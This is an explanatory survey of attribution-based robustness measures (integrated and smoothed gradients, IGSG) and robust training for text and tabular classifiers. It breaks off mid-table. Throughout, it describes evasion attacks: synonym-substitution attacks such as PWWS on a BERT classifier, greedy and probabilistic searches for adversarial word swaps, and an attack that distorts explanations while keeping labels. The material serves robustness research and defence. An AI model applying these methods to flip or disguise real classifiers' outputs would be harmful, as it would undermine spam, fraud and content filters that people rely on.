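# Attribution-based robustness measures and semantic-similarity-aware robust training for text classifiers

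## Categorical inputs, text inputs and gradient attributions

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as spam or legitimate mail, a favourable or unfavourable review, or the topic of a news item. Most modern text classifiers are neural networks, and replacing a few words with near-equivalents can flip their label even though a human reader would see no reason for it. A classifier's robustness is how well it resists such changes. Researchers usually measure robustness by attacking the classifier and counting the failures. An approach that needs less computation uses the network's gradients, the derivatives of its output with respect to its input. If the output changes steeply with one input feature, the label is probably easy to flip by changing that feature. Attribution methods, which researchers developed to explain predictions, condense these gradients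 into one number per feature.

*Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) combines two of these methods into Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG), a robustness measure that can be computed without running an attack and also serves as a penalty during training. IGSG was designed for categorical data, mainly tables. Text is also categorical, though it is an awkward case.

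### From table rows and sentences to vectors

A categorical input consists of features that each take one value from a finite, unordered set. For example, a row in an advertising log records the weekday, the website and the type of device. A sentence is also a categorical input, because each position holds one token (a word or a piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. A network can only calculate with numbers, but numbering the values 1, 2, 3 would impose an order that they don't have.

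The standard way to encode a categorical value is as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the position of the chosen value and 0 elsewhere. *Adversarial Learning and Explainability in Structured Datasets* (Chalasani, Sadagopan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a row with three columns: a categorical one with three possible values, an ordinary number, and a categorical one with two possible values. The row (2, 3.5, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0, 3.5, 1, 0). The first three entries encode "second value of three", the number is unchanged, and the last two entries encode "first value of two". Any two different one-hot vectors of the same length are equally far apart, so the encoding doesn't represent which values are similar. The vectors can also get long. A weekday needs 7 entries, but the website column in the paper's advertising data needs about 50,000.

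Text models therefore convert each token into an embedding, a shorter vector of learned numbers that can represent a token or a categorical value. For example, a vocabulary of three words, "good", "fine" and "bad", might have the embeddings (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.7, 0.1). These embeddings form the rows of a matrix, and multiplying the one-hot vector for "fine", (0, 1, 0), by that matrix gives the second row, (0.8, 0.2). The network adjusts the rows during training along with its other weights, and words with similar roles tend to end up with embeddings near each other.

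*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes a text classifier as two functions applied in sequence. The first turns a text of $p$ tokens into a matrix with one $d$-number embedding per token, and the second turns that matrix into a score for each label. Only the second function has gradients in the ordinary sense. It accepts any numbers as input, including a point halfway between the embeddings of "fine" and "bad" where no word exists. Gradient methods for text depend on the function accepting such inputs, but this also causes many of their problems.

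### Evasion attacks and adversarial training

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model assigns a wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists demonstrations from 2004 against spam filters, so text was among the early targets.

An attack needs a limit, since an attacker who may replace the whole input proves nothing by changing the label. For images the limit is usually a distance: each pixel may shift a little, and the altered picture stays inside a small ball around the original. *AdvCat* (2022) makes the point that this assumption does not hold for categorical data. There is nothing slightly to the side of Tuesday. The natural limit is a count, and Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*,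 state the attacker's problem this way:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_0 \le \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original input, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the altered input. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. $S(x)$ is the set of altered inputs available to the attacker, $\|x' - x\|_0$ counts the features that differ, and $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest number of features the attacker may change. For a sentiment classifier, Xu and colleagues let $S(x)$ contain the sentences in which synonyms replace some words. A word's substitution set contains the words that may replace it.

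Finding the best $x'$ requires searching through combinations of changes. A row with 20 columns of 10 values each, and a budget of three changes, has 846,630 altered versions. A 45-word text with ten substitutes per word and a budget of five has more than 120 billion. Attackers mostly use greedy search, ranking the features by influence on the output and changing the influential ones step by step. The computation grows with the budget times the number of values, whereas that of exhaustive search grows exponentially in the budget. However, greedy search can miss the strongest attack. Xu and colleagues try to avoid both problems by giving each feature a probability distribution over its values. They use gradients to shift those distributions towards a higher expected loss, then draw concrete inputs from them.

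Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a specified attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 30 of those 90, its adversarial accuracy is 60%. The figure means little without the attack, the budget and the substitution sets, because a weak attack leaves it high. NIST describes a history of defences that looked good under weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

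Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss. Each step runs an attack on a batch of examples against the current model, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, training minimises over $\theta$ the same loss that the attacker maximises over $x'$. NIST counts it among the few defences that have remained effective, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data, and running an attack in every training step takes a lot of computation. Categorical data makes this computation slower, because a combinatorial search handles examples one at a time, while a gradient attack can process a whole batch.

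Adversarial training also changes which features a model relies on, which is one reason to suspect that attributions and robustness are related. Chalasani and colleagues trained logistic models, which convert a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, on real advertising data with up to about 100,000 sparse features. On some of these datasets, adversarial training cut the number of significant weights by a factor of 20, while the models ranked unaltered test cases about as well as before. Their analysis suggests that this happens because weights tend to shrink towards zero when a feature's correlation with the label is smaller than the permitted shift. However, their adversary moved every entry of the one-hot vector by up to 0.01, which is impossible in a real record. The result therefore concerns attributions under adversarial training and doesn't show how well the models would withstand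 an actual swap of one category for another.

### Integrated gradients

An attribution assigns each input feature a number measuring how much it contributed to the model's output. The gradient at the input is the obvious candidate, but it can be zero for a feature that did contribute. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ an attribution of zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output. Networks behave like this whenever they are already confident in a label.

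Their answer, integrated gradients (IG), adds up gradients along the whole way from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. With $F$ for the model's output, $x$ for the input and $x'$ now for the baseline, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)\, da$$

As $a$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + a(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along that line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's change from its baseline value. For the flat-topped function, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the function's full increase.

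A function of two variables shows how the attributions are divided between features. Take $F = x_1 x_2 + x_1$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The points on the line between them are $(a, a)$, with $a$ running from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 + 1$, which equals $a + 1$ on the line and averages 1.5. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which equals $a$ and averages 0.5. Both features change by 1, so the attributions are 1.5 and 0.5. They sum to 2, which is the change in output from $F(0,0) = 0$ to $F(1,1) = 2$. The $x_1$ term is attributed entirely to the first feature, and the product is split evenly between the two. The plain gradients at (1, 1) are 2 and 1, which sum to 3, more than the actual change of 2.

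The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. This gives a practical check, because a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With ten steps, each using the gradient at its far end, the example yields 1.55 and 0.55, which together are 5% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and they recommend comparing the total with the output change and adding steps if the two don't match. Each text token has many embedding coordinates, and Ivankay and colleagues sum the attributions over these to get one number per token.

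Completeness does not determine how credit is divided among the features. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first feature all the credit, because it is the smaller one along the entire line from baseline to input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the features on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to published counterexamples to their claim that integrated gradients is the unique method satisfying certain axioms, and then establishes uniqueness under other sets of axioms. The baseline must also be chosen. A black image is a natural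 way to represent the absence of input to an image model, but the all-zero embedding commonly used for text does not correspond to any sentence.

### Smoothed gradients

A second weakness of the plain gradient is jitter. Consider $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$. It never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line $f(x) = x$, yet its derivative swings between −9 and 11. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, plotted the gradients of an image classifier between two pictures that a person could not tell apart, and saw fluctuations of this sort. They proposed the smoothed gradient, an average of gradients over several randomly perturbed copies of the input:

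$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + z_k)$$

Each $z_k$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the jittery function, with $\sigma = 0.01$ and enough copies, the average settles near 1, the overall slope visible on the graph. On photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth, so these settings are conventions from image work that need not suit other inputs.

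The idea that averaging stabilises attributions has firmer support. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that the smoothed gradient of a model is the ordinary gradient of a blurred version of that model. If the output never exceeds $B$ in size and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed gradients at two inputs differ by at most $2B/\sigma^2$ times the distance between the inputs. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts this bound to a quarter, but it also blurs the model more, so the more stable attribution describes a function further from the model in use.

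### Stable predictions and stable explanations

A classifier has prediction robustness if admissible changes to an input do not alter the predicted label. It has attribution robustness if admissible changes that preserve the label also keep the attributions similar. A classifier can have either property without the other.

Ivankay and colleagues built an attack that hunts for word substitutions which leave the label alone and disturb the attributions as much as possible. One of their examples is a news item about Romania courting a US military base. The attack turned "Rumsfeld" into "Clinton", "location" into "places" and "Romania" into "Rumania". The classifier's confidence in the correct topic, World, barely moved, from 0.99 to 0.97. The integrated-gradients attributions of the words before and after had a correlation of −0.07, which is to say none. The prediction held and the explanation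 did not. (The attack drew its substitutes from word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, and still offered Clinton for Rumsfeld.)

The reverse case can occur even in a linear model. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, its gradient is the same list of weights at every input, so an attacker cannot shift the gradient attribution, but a small change can flip the label of an input close to the decision boundary. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) also changed predictions while keeping attributions similar in deep image classifiers. Their attack jointly minimises a loss that pushes the prediction towards a wrong class and a loss that pushes the attribution map towards one the attacker chooses. The resulting images were misclassified, but their maps closely resembled those of the originals, so an analyst looking for unusual maps would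 not have detected the manipulation.

*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, cites research that blames manipulable attributions more on the network's jagged decision boundaries than on the attribution methods. Jagged boundaries also harm predictions, so one might expect robust predictions and stable explanations to occur together. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) concludes that robust classification does not necessarily bring robust explanations, although several earlier studies found that models with stable explanations resisted ordinary attacks better. Stable explanations can also be wrong, as *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) acknowledges. For example, a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable but would not explain any individual prediction.

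IGSG concerns the robustness of predictions. It uses attributions as a tool meant to track the risk that an attacker changes the label.

### How text differs from a table

- Most table columns have a handful of possible values, with exceptions such as the website column above. In text every position draws on the same vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so the one-hot form of a 45-token news item with a 30,000-token vocabulary has 1.35 million entries.
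- A table has a fixed set of columns, each with its own meaning. In a text the meaning of a position depends on its neighbours, and lengths vary: the news items that Ivankay and colleagues used average 45 tokens, the articles in their fake-news dataset 919. Inserting one word moves everything after it.
- Text classifiers work on learned embeddings, in which some words lie close together and others far apart. Many defences for text exploit this closeness, and Xu and colleagues note that such defences are hard to apply to categorical data in general.
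- A substitution in text has to preserve meaning, or the correct label may change with it. Swapping "good" for "fine" in a review tests the classifier, while swapping "good" for "bad" writes a different review, and a count of changed words treats the two alike.

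## Measuring robustness on categorical data with integrated and smoothed gradients

A single changed value can flip a classifier's label for two reasons. The classifier may depend so heavily on one feature that changing it is enough, or the input may already lie close to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. Zhou and colleagues designed IGSG to evaluate both. The score covers what they call the attributional sensitivity of each feature, roughly how strongly the output depends on it, and it also covers the decision boundary. Their theoretical analysis identifies these two properties as significant influences on adversarial risk, which is the average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input:

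$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x),\ \|x'-x\|_0 \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

Computing $R$ exactly would mean solving the attacker's search problem for every input, which IGSG avoids.

An earlier analysis, *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022), which shares four authors with the IGSG paper, used information theory to identify the factors that make classifiers of categorical data vulnerable. Information theory measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so it suits measuring how much a prediction depends on particular features.

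Small invented models show how integrated gradients and smoothed gradients can each track this risk. The accompanying formulas are reconstructed from the description above and are not Zhou and colleagues' exact definitions.

### Why concentrated attribution is a risk

A fraud classifier might add up one contribution per column and predict "fraud" when the total exceeds 0.5. Each column has a neutral value that contributes nothing, and the row of neutral values serves as the baseline. Because the model is additive, the integrated-gradients attribution of a column equals its contribution.

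Suppose the attributions for a fraudulent row are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The total is 1, so the classifier detects the fraud. If the attacker sets the first column to its neutral value, the total falls to 0.2 and the classifier misses the fraud. Now suppose another classifier gives the same row the attributions (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). Setting any one column to its neutral value leaves a total of at least 0.66, so this classifier still detects the fraud. The attacker has to change a second column, which lowers the total to about 0.33.

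More generally, an attacker who may neutralise $k$ columns can remove at most the sum of the $k$ largest attributions. For a fixed total, that sum is smallest when all the attributions are equal. A classifier that spread its total of 1 evenly over 100 columns would withstand 49 neutral replacements. The sum of the squared attributions is a simple measure of concentration, and is 0.66 for the first classifier and 0.33 for the second. It is also large when large contributions cancel. The attributions (0.9, 0.9, −0.8) add up to 1, but their squares add up to 2.26, and neutralising the first column would leave a total of 0.1.

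The limit of 0.34 depends on the baseline, because an attribution measures the difference from the baseline value, and an attacker can choose a value that contributes less. If another value of the first column contributed −0.5, swapping it in would remove 0.84 from the evenly spread total, which is enough to flip the label.

The case for spreading attributions also depends on what changes the attacker can make. In the advertising experiments described earlier, adversarial training instead left the models relying on fewer features, but the adversary there could shift every one-hot entry slightly. Against a linear model, such an adversary does damage proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the weights (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). Training against it therefore doesn't favor the more even weights, whereas training against an adversary who can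 replace a few values completely does.

### Interactions between features and the smoothed gradient

The additive argument fails when the effect of one feature depends on another. In the table below, a feature is 1 if it has its original value and 0 if the attacker has replaced it with the baseline value. All three models output 1 on the original input. The product model outputs 1 only when all three features are present, and the either-or model outputs 1 when at least one of two features is present.

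| Model | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Largest drop, one change | Largest drop, two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: $0.8x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product: $x_1 x_2 x_3$ | 0.33 each | 1 each | 0.81 each | 1 | 1 |
| Either-or: $1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ | 0.5 each | 0 each | 0.1 each | 0 | 1 |

The product model's three features have equal attributions, yet replacing one of them removes the whole score. Integrated gradients divides the credit for the joint effect among the three features, but an attacker only has to replace one to eliminate that effect. For the either-or model, the attributions underestimate robustness. They imply that one replacement would halve the score, but the score stays the same because the other feature is still there.

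The plain gradient at the input gets both of these cases right for a single change. However, its value of zero for the either-or model is misleading when two changes are allowed, since replacing both features causes a drop of 1. The smoothed gradient in the table averages over copies of the input in which each feature has a 10% chance of replacement. A feature has a gradient of 1 in the tenth of copies where the other feature has been replaced and 0 in the rest, so the average is 0.1. This nonzero value indicates that two changes could matter, but it greatly underestimates the drop they cause.

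The noise in this example differs from the Gaussian noise of the original smoothed gradient. Adding Gaussian noise to a one-hot weekday such as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) might give (0.04, 0.97, −0.06, …), which does not represent any weekday. The natural alternative for discrete values is resampling, in which each feature keeps its value with some probability and otherwise takes another value from its set. The model could then receive every copy as an input, although some copies may be implausible combinations. The replacement rate can be chosen to match the attacker's budget. With 20 columns, a rate of 10% changes two columns on average.

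One-hot features have an entry for each possible value, so the gradient can also be used to estimate the effect of specific swaps. If the derivative of the score is 0.3 for the Tuesday entry and −0.2 for the Friday entry, then changing Tuesday to Friday should lower the score by about 0.5. One gradient computation gives such an estimate for every possible swap. However, these estimates assume that the score changes linearly between the two categories, and a network's output can be far from linear over that distance. Averaging gradients over several perturbed copies of the input reduces the influence of small local fluctuations but doesn't remove this error.

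Some evidence from images suggests that smoothed gradients carry information about the decision boundary. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses an attack to find adversarial versions of an image, then compares the smoothed gradients at the original and altered versions. Its theory suggests that the two are more alike in models with randomized smoothing, which average their predictions over noisy copies of the input, and an experiment with ResNet50, a deep image network, supports this. Where the two gradients agree, the gradient at the original input indicates how the nearby boundary is oriented, without a search for the boundary. These experiments add noise to pixels, so they leave open whether the same holds for changes between categories.

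### Using the score as a training penalty

A penalty is a term added to the training loss that grows with some undesirable property of the model. The simplest penalty of this kind is input gradient regularization, which *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) gives as

$$\min_{\theta}\; H(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x H(y, \hat{y})\|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's output, $H$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large when a small change in the input would change the loss a lot. The same paper describes adversarial training as implicitly flattening these gradients, whereas the penalty does so explicitly.

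The IGSG-based penalty reduces adversarial risk by suppressing the model's sensitivity to its categorical attributes, in Zhou and colleagues' description. With the simple measures from above, a penalty in this spirit would be

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(f(x), y) + \lambda_1 \sum_i IG_i^2 + \lambda_2\, \|\hat{M}(x)\|^2$$

where $\hat{M}(x)$ is the smoothed gradient. This too is a reconstruction. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages the model from relying on a few features, and the $\lambda_2$ term discourages steep changes around the input.

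Such a penalty helps most when several features carry the same information. Suppose a model with the score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ has to output 1 when both features are 1, and the two features always occur together in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well, so training without the penalty favours neither. If training minimises the squared error plus 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are (0.44, 0.44). The output is then 0.89, and replacing one feature removes only half of it. If only one informative feature exists, its best weight is 0.8. The penalty then makes the fit worse, and replacing that feature still removes the entire score.

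The penalty also adds computation to each training step, because it contains derivatives with respect to the input that training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights. Research on the stability of explanations involves a similar computational burden. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that evaluating the robustness of attributions often requires second-order input gradients.

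### What a method without attacks saves

For the earlier row with 20 columns of ten values each and a budget of three changes, a greedy search that tries every remaining single change at each step needs 180 + 171 + 162 = 513 evaluations, compared with hundreds of thousands for an exhaustive search. A gradient score with 20 integration steps and 20 noisy copies needs 40 gradient computations. If each takes about as much compute as three ordinary evaluations, the total is equivalent to about 120 evaluations, regardless of the budget. The advantage over greedy search grows with the number of values, because a column with 50,000 websites adds 49,999 candidates to the first greedy step but only lengthens the vector in the gradient computation.

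The computational saving is less clear when the comparison is adversarial training with gradient-based attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies adversarial training in which the attacker may change only a limited number of input entries. The two methods it describes as strongest, sAT and sTRADES, run 20 attack steps in every training step, and cutting these to one lowers robust accuracy considerably. A penalty with 20 integration steps and 20 noisy copies would need more gradient computations than 20 attack steps do, plus second derivatives. Whether training with the penalty is faster than adversarial training therefore depends on how few integration steps and noisy copies it needs.

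A better argument for avoiding attacks in training is that adversarial training depends on how good its attack is. If a greedy search misses the damaging combinations, the model never trains on them. This can easily happen with the either-or model from the table. Neither replacement has any effect by itself, so if changing other features gives even tiny gains, a greedy search will use its budget on those.

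Greedy search has guarantees when the attacker's objective is submodular, meaning that each further change adds no more to the attacker's gain than it would have added earlier. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack* observes that attacks on graphs and on text classifiers both rely on this property, explicitly or implicitly. If extra changes also never reduce the attacker's gain, then by a standard result greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible gain. A greedy attack that lowers a score by 0.25 then implies that no attack within the same budget can lower it by more than about 0.40. If the score has to fall by 0.45 for the label to flip, the prediction is provably safe from attacks within that budget.

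With this property, a search through a few hundred candidates can support conclusions about hundreds of thousands. Many classifiers lack it, as the either-or model shows, and the same paper warns that enforcing strict submodularity restricts the choice of classifier or makes it less useful. Bao and colleagues also used greedy search for certification, which means proving that no allowed change flips a prediction. They note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. A certification proof is stronger evidence of robustness than a low IGSG score, which summarises the model's behaviour but doesn't rule out any particular attack.

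Xu and colleagues kept the attack and tried to make it efficient enough for training. With $\pi$ for the distribution over altered inputs that their probabilistic attack adjusts, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}\big[L(f(x'), y)\big]$$

Suppose a column has three possible values, which would give losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. If they are equally probable, the expected loss is 0.5. Shifting all the probability to the second value raises the expected loss smoothly to 0.9, and a gradient method can follow this path even though the column has no intermediate values. When the other columns are held fixed, the expected loss is a weighted average over one column's values, so putting all the probability on the value with the highest loss never lowers it. The best distribution can therefore always be a single concrete input, and allowing probabilities does not by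 itself distort the attacker's problem.

When many columns interact, gradient steps can still settle on a combination that no small shift in probability improves, even though a better one exists. Sampled inputs can also exceed the budget, because a distribution that changes three columns on average will sometimes produce inputs with four or five changes. In adversarial training, the model then learns from inputs drawn from these distributions.

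If the smoothed gradient in IGSG uses resampled categories, both it and this approach average over random discrete inputs near the original. Xu and colleagues shift the distribution towards damaging inputs, while the smoothed gradient keeps it centred on the original input. The probabilistic attack should therefore be better at finding rare damaging combinations, but it requires a separate optimisation for every training example.

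### The reported gains

Zhou and colleagues tested IGSG on categorical datasets from various domains and concluded that both the score and the penalty are effective. Training with the penalty beat state-of-the-art robust training methods by about 0.4 to 12.2 percentage points in average adversarial accuracy, especially on high-dimensional datasets. Their code is public, which should make the comparison easier to repeat.

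The gains range from 0.4 to 12.2 points, so on 1,000 test inputs, between 4 and 122 more inputs withstand the attack. An adversarial accuracy of 60% measured on 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of test inputs alone. Testing every method on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise than that standard error implies, and averaging over datasets also helps, but gains near 0.4 points are still close to a tie.

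The larger advantage in high dimensions has at least two plausible explanations. A model with more features can spread its reliance more widely, so the penalty may have a greater effect. Alternatively, the compared methods may get worse, because the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of features and any adversarial training among these methods would cover a shrinking share of them. The second explanation would favour IGSG only as long as nobody builds a better search. The overall margin doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

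Gains from the penalty are also indirect evidence that the score measures robustness. They indicate that lowering the score during training tends to improve resistance to attacks. They don't show whether, of two classifiers trained without the penalty, the one with the better score also resists attacks better, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know. It may not, because chance differences in redundancy or scale could affect the score and the attack result differently.

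### Domain knowledge, attack costs and models without gradients

IGSG doesn't require information about which values resemble each other, which is often unavailable for the tabular attributes that particularly interest Zhou and colleagues. *AdvCat*, an earlier paper from the same circle of researchers, argues that domain knowledge makes the search for adversarial examples more efficient but prevents the resulting attacks from being extended to new domains. It also notes that most attacks on categorical data, such as the white-box version of the text attack TextBugger, require access to the model's internals. The paper calls for assessments that depend on neither the domain nor the type of model.

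IGSG meets only the first of these demands, since it requires a model with useful gradients. Decision trees, which are popular for tabular data, don't have any. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and returns a fixed score for each combination of results, so its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Both integrated and smoothed gradients would be zero at nearly every point, even if a single change to the input could flip the tree's prediction.

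*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev et al., 2023) transfers robustness from neural networks to tree models. The method first trains TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, with adversarial training, then uses its learned embeddings of the categorical values as inputs to ordinary tree models. This plausibly works because adversarial training moves the embeddings of values that an attacker can easily swap closer together. Those values are then harder to separate by splitting on embedding coordinates, so a swap is less likely to change the tree's prediction.

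They tried this with random forests, LightGBM, CatBoost and gradient-boosted stumps, which combine many trees that each have only one split. The robust embeddings increased robustness significantly in almost all set-ups. Models using them also outperformed models from an existing robust training method for trees, which limits the total size of the attacker's changes (the $l_1$ distance). That comparison covers only stumps, because the existing method would have taken too long to train enough deeper trees on such high-dimensional data.

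Kireev and colleagues measured the attacker's budget in dollars, allowing $10 for attacks on IEEECIS, $1 for BAF and $100 for Credit, their three datasets. In the TabNet experiments, the attacks used for training and evaluation had the same cost limit. This fairly tests whether a defence works against the attacker it was built for, but an attacker with a different cost structure might do better.

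The conclusion about concentrated attributions can reverse when some features cost more to change than others. Suppose it costs $100 to change the first column of the fraud example and $5 to change each of the others. With $10, the attacker can neutralise the second and third columns. The classifier with attributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) keeps a score of 0.8 and still detects the fraud, while the one with (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) drops to 0.34 and misses it. Relying on one feature works well if the attacker can't afford to change it. A penalty that only evens out attributions would make the first classifier worse, so the penalty would need weights that reflect how hard each feature is to change.

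## Choosing which word changes count as small

A count of changed words doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so a test that relies on it can record a correct label change as a failure. For example, a classifier is correct to change its label when "great" becomes "awful" in a favourable review.

Measuring a text classifier's robustness therefore requires giving each word a set of substitutes that preserve the meaning, or at least the correct label. No automatic method does this reliably, and the choice of substitutes can change the same classifier's measured robustness from very poor to fairly good.

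### Where candidate words come from

The most obvious source of small word changes is a thesaurus. WordNet, a lexical database of English, lists each word's senses and a set of synonyms for each sense. People compiled these sets, so they are mostly accurate, but they omit many names and much slang. A bigger problem is that attack programs tend to pool the synonyms from all of a word's senses, including senses the sentence doesn't use. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate this with the review sentence "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the only other word in WordNet's set for that sense is "commend". A second sense, to push for something, adds "urge" and "advocate".

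Two filters built on the same thesaurus therefore allow different words for this sentence. A filter that pools the senses allows "commend", "urge" and "advocate", so the attacker may submit "I highly urge it". A filter that first identifies the sense allows only "commend". Suppose a sentiment classifier still labels the sentence favourable with "commend" or "advocate", but not with "urge". It then passes on this sentence only under the second filter.

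In practice, the pooling often produces synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful attacks on a news-topic classifier built from the pretrained language model BERT. The attacks came from PWWS, a program that takes its substitutes from WordNet. Of about 26,600 replaced words, 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% received one in a wrong sense. These shares are approximate because the software used to identify each original word's sense makes mistakes.

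HowNet, a Chinese and English lexicon, describes each word sense by elementary units of meaning called sememes. Words with the same sememes can serve as substitutes. This usually gives more candidates than a synonym list, but they are less close in meaning.

Word vectors provide candidates for any word that has a vector. The program takes the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the original word's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ordinary word vectors come from statistics about which words occur near each other, and antonyms occur in nearly the same contexts. For example, both "expensive" and "inexpensive" often precede "restaurant". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive" as the five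 nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, even though "cheaper" and "inexpensive" reverse the meaning.

Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. With $d$ for one minus the cosine similarity, $v$ for the original vectors and $v'$ for the adjusted ones, it minimises

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)) + \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d(v'_u, v'_w) + \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max(0,\, d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j))$$

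If two words have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and so a distance of 0.3, the penalty is 0.7 if they are antonyms and 0.3 if they are synonyms. The antonym penalty falls to zero once the two vectors are perpendicular, while the synonym penalty reaches zero only when they point the same way. The third sum penalises original neighbours that drift apart, so words missing from the lists move along with the words around them.

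Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted word vectors using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, which took under two minutes on a laptop. The neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity, the vectors' rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe. For a stronger set of vectors it rose from 0.69 to 0.74, close to the 0.78 that individual annotators reach on average.

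Counter-fitting separates antonyms well but does little to separate words that are merely related. After the adjustment, the neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC". A list of antonyms is unlikely to contain pairs of politicians, which probably also explains why the attack on explanations described earlier offered "Clinton" for "Rumsfeld". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points out that counter-fitting also pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart without considering where other words lie. The paper's own method moves a pair only when the distance between them is wrong relative to other words, for instance when a word is closer to some other word than to its synonym. Both methods still give each word a single vector, so they can't separate its senses any better than a pooled thesaurus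 can.

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to fill in hidden words using their context. If "great" is hidden in "the food was great", the model proposes words that fit the gap, which could include both "good" and "terrible". Some attacks leave the original word visible to draw the proposals closer to it. Chiang and Lee took words that an attack had replaced in news items, collected the top 30 candidates from three of these sources, and sorted the candidates using WordNet as the reference.

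| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
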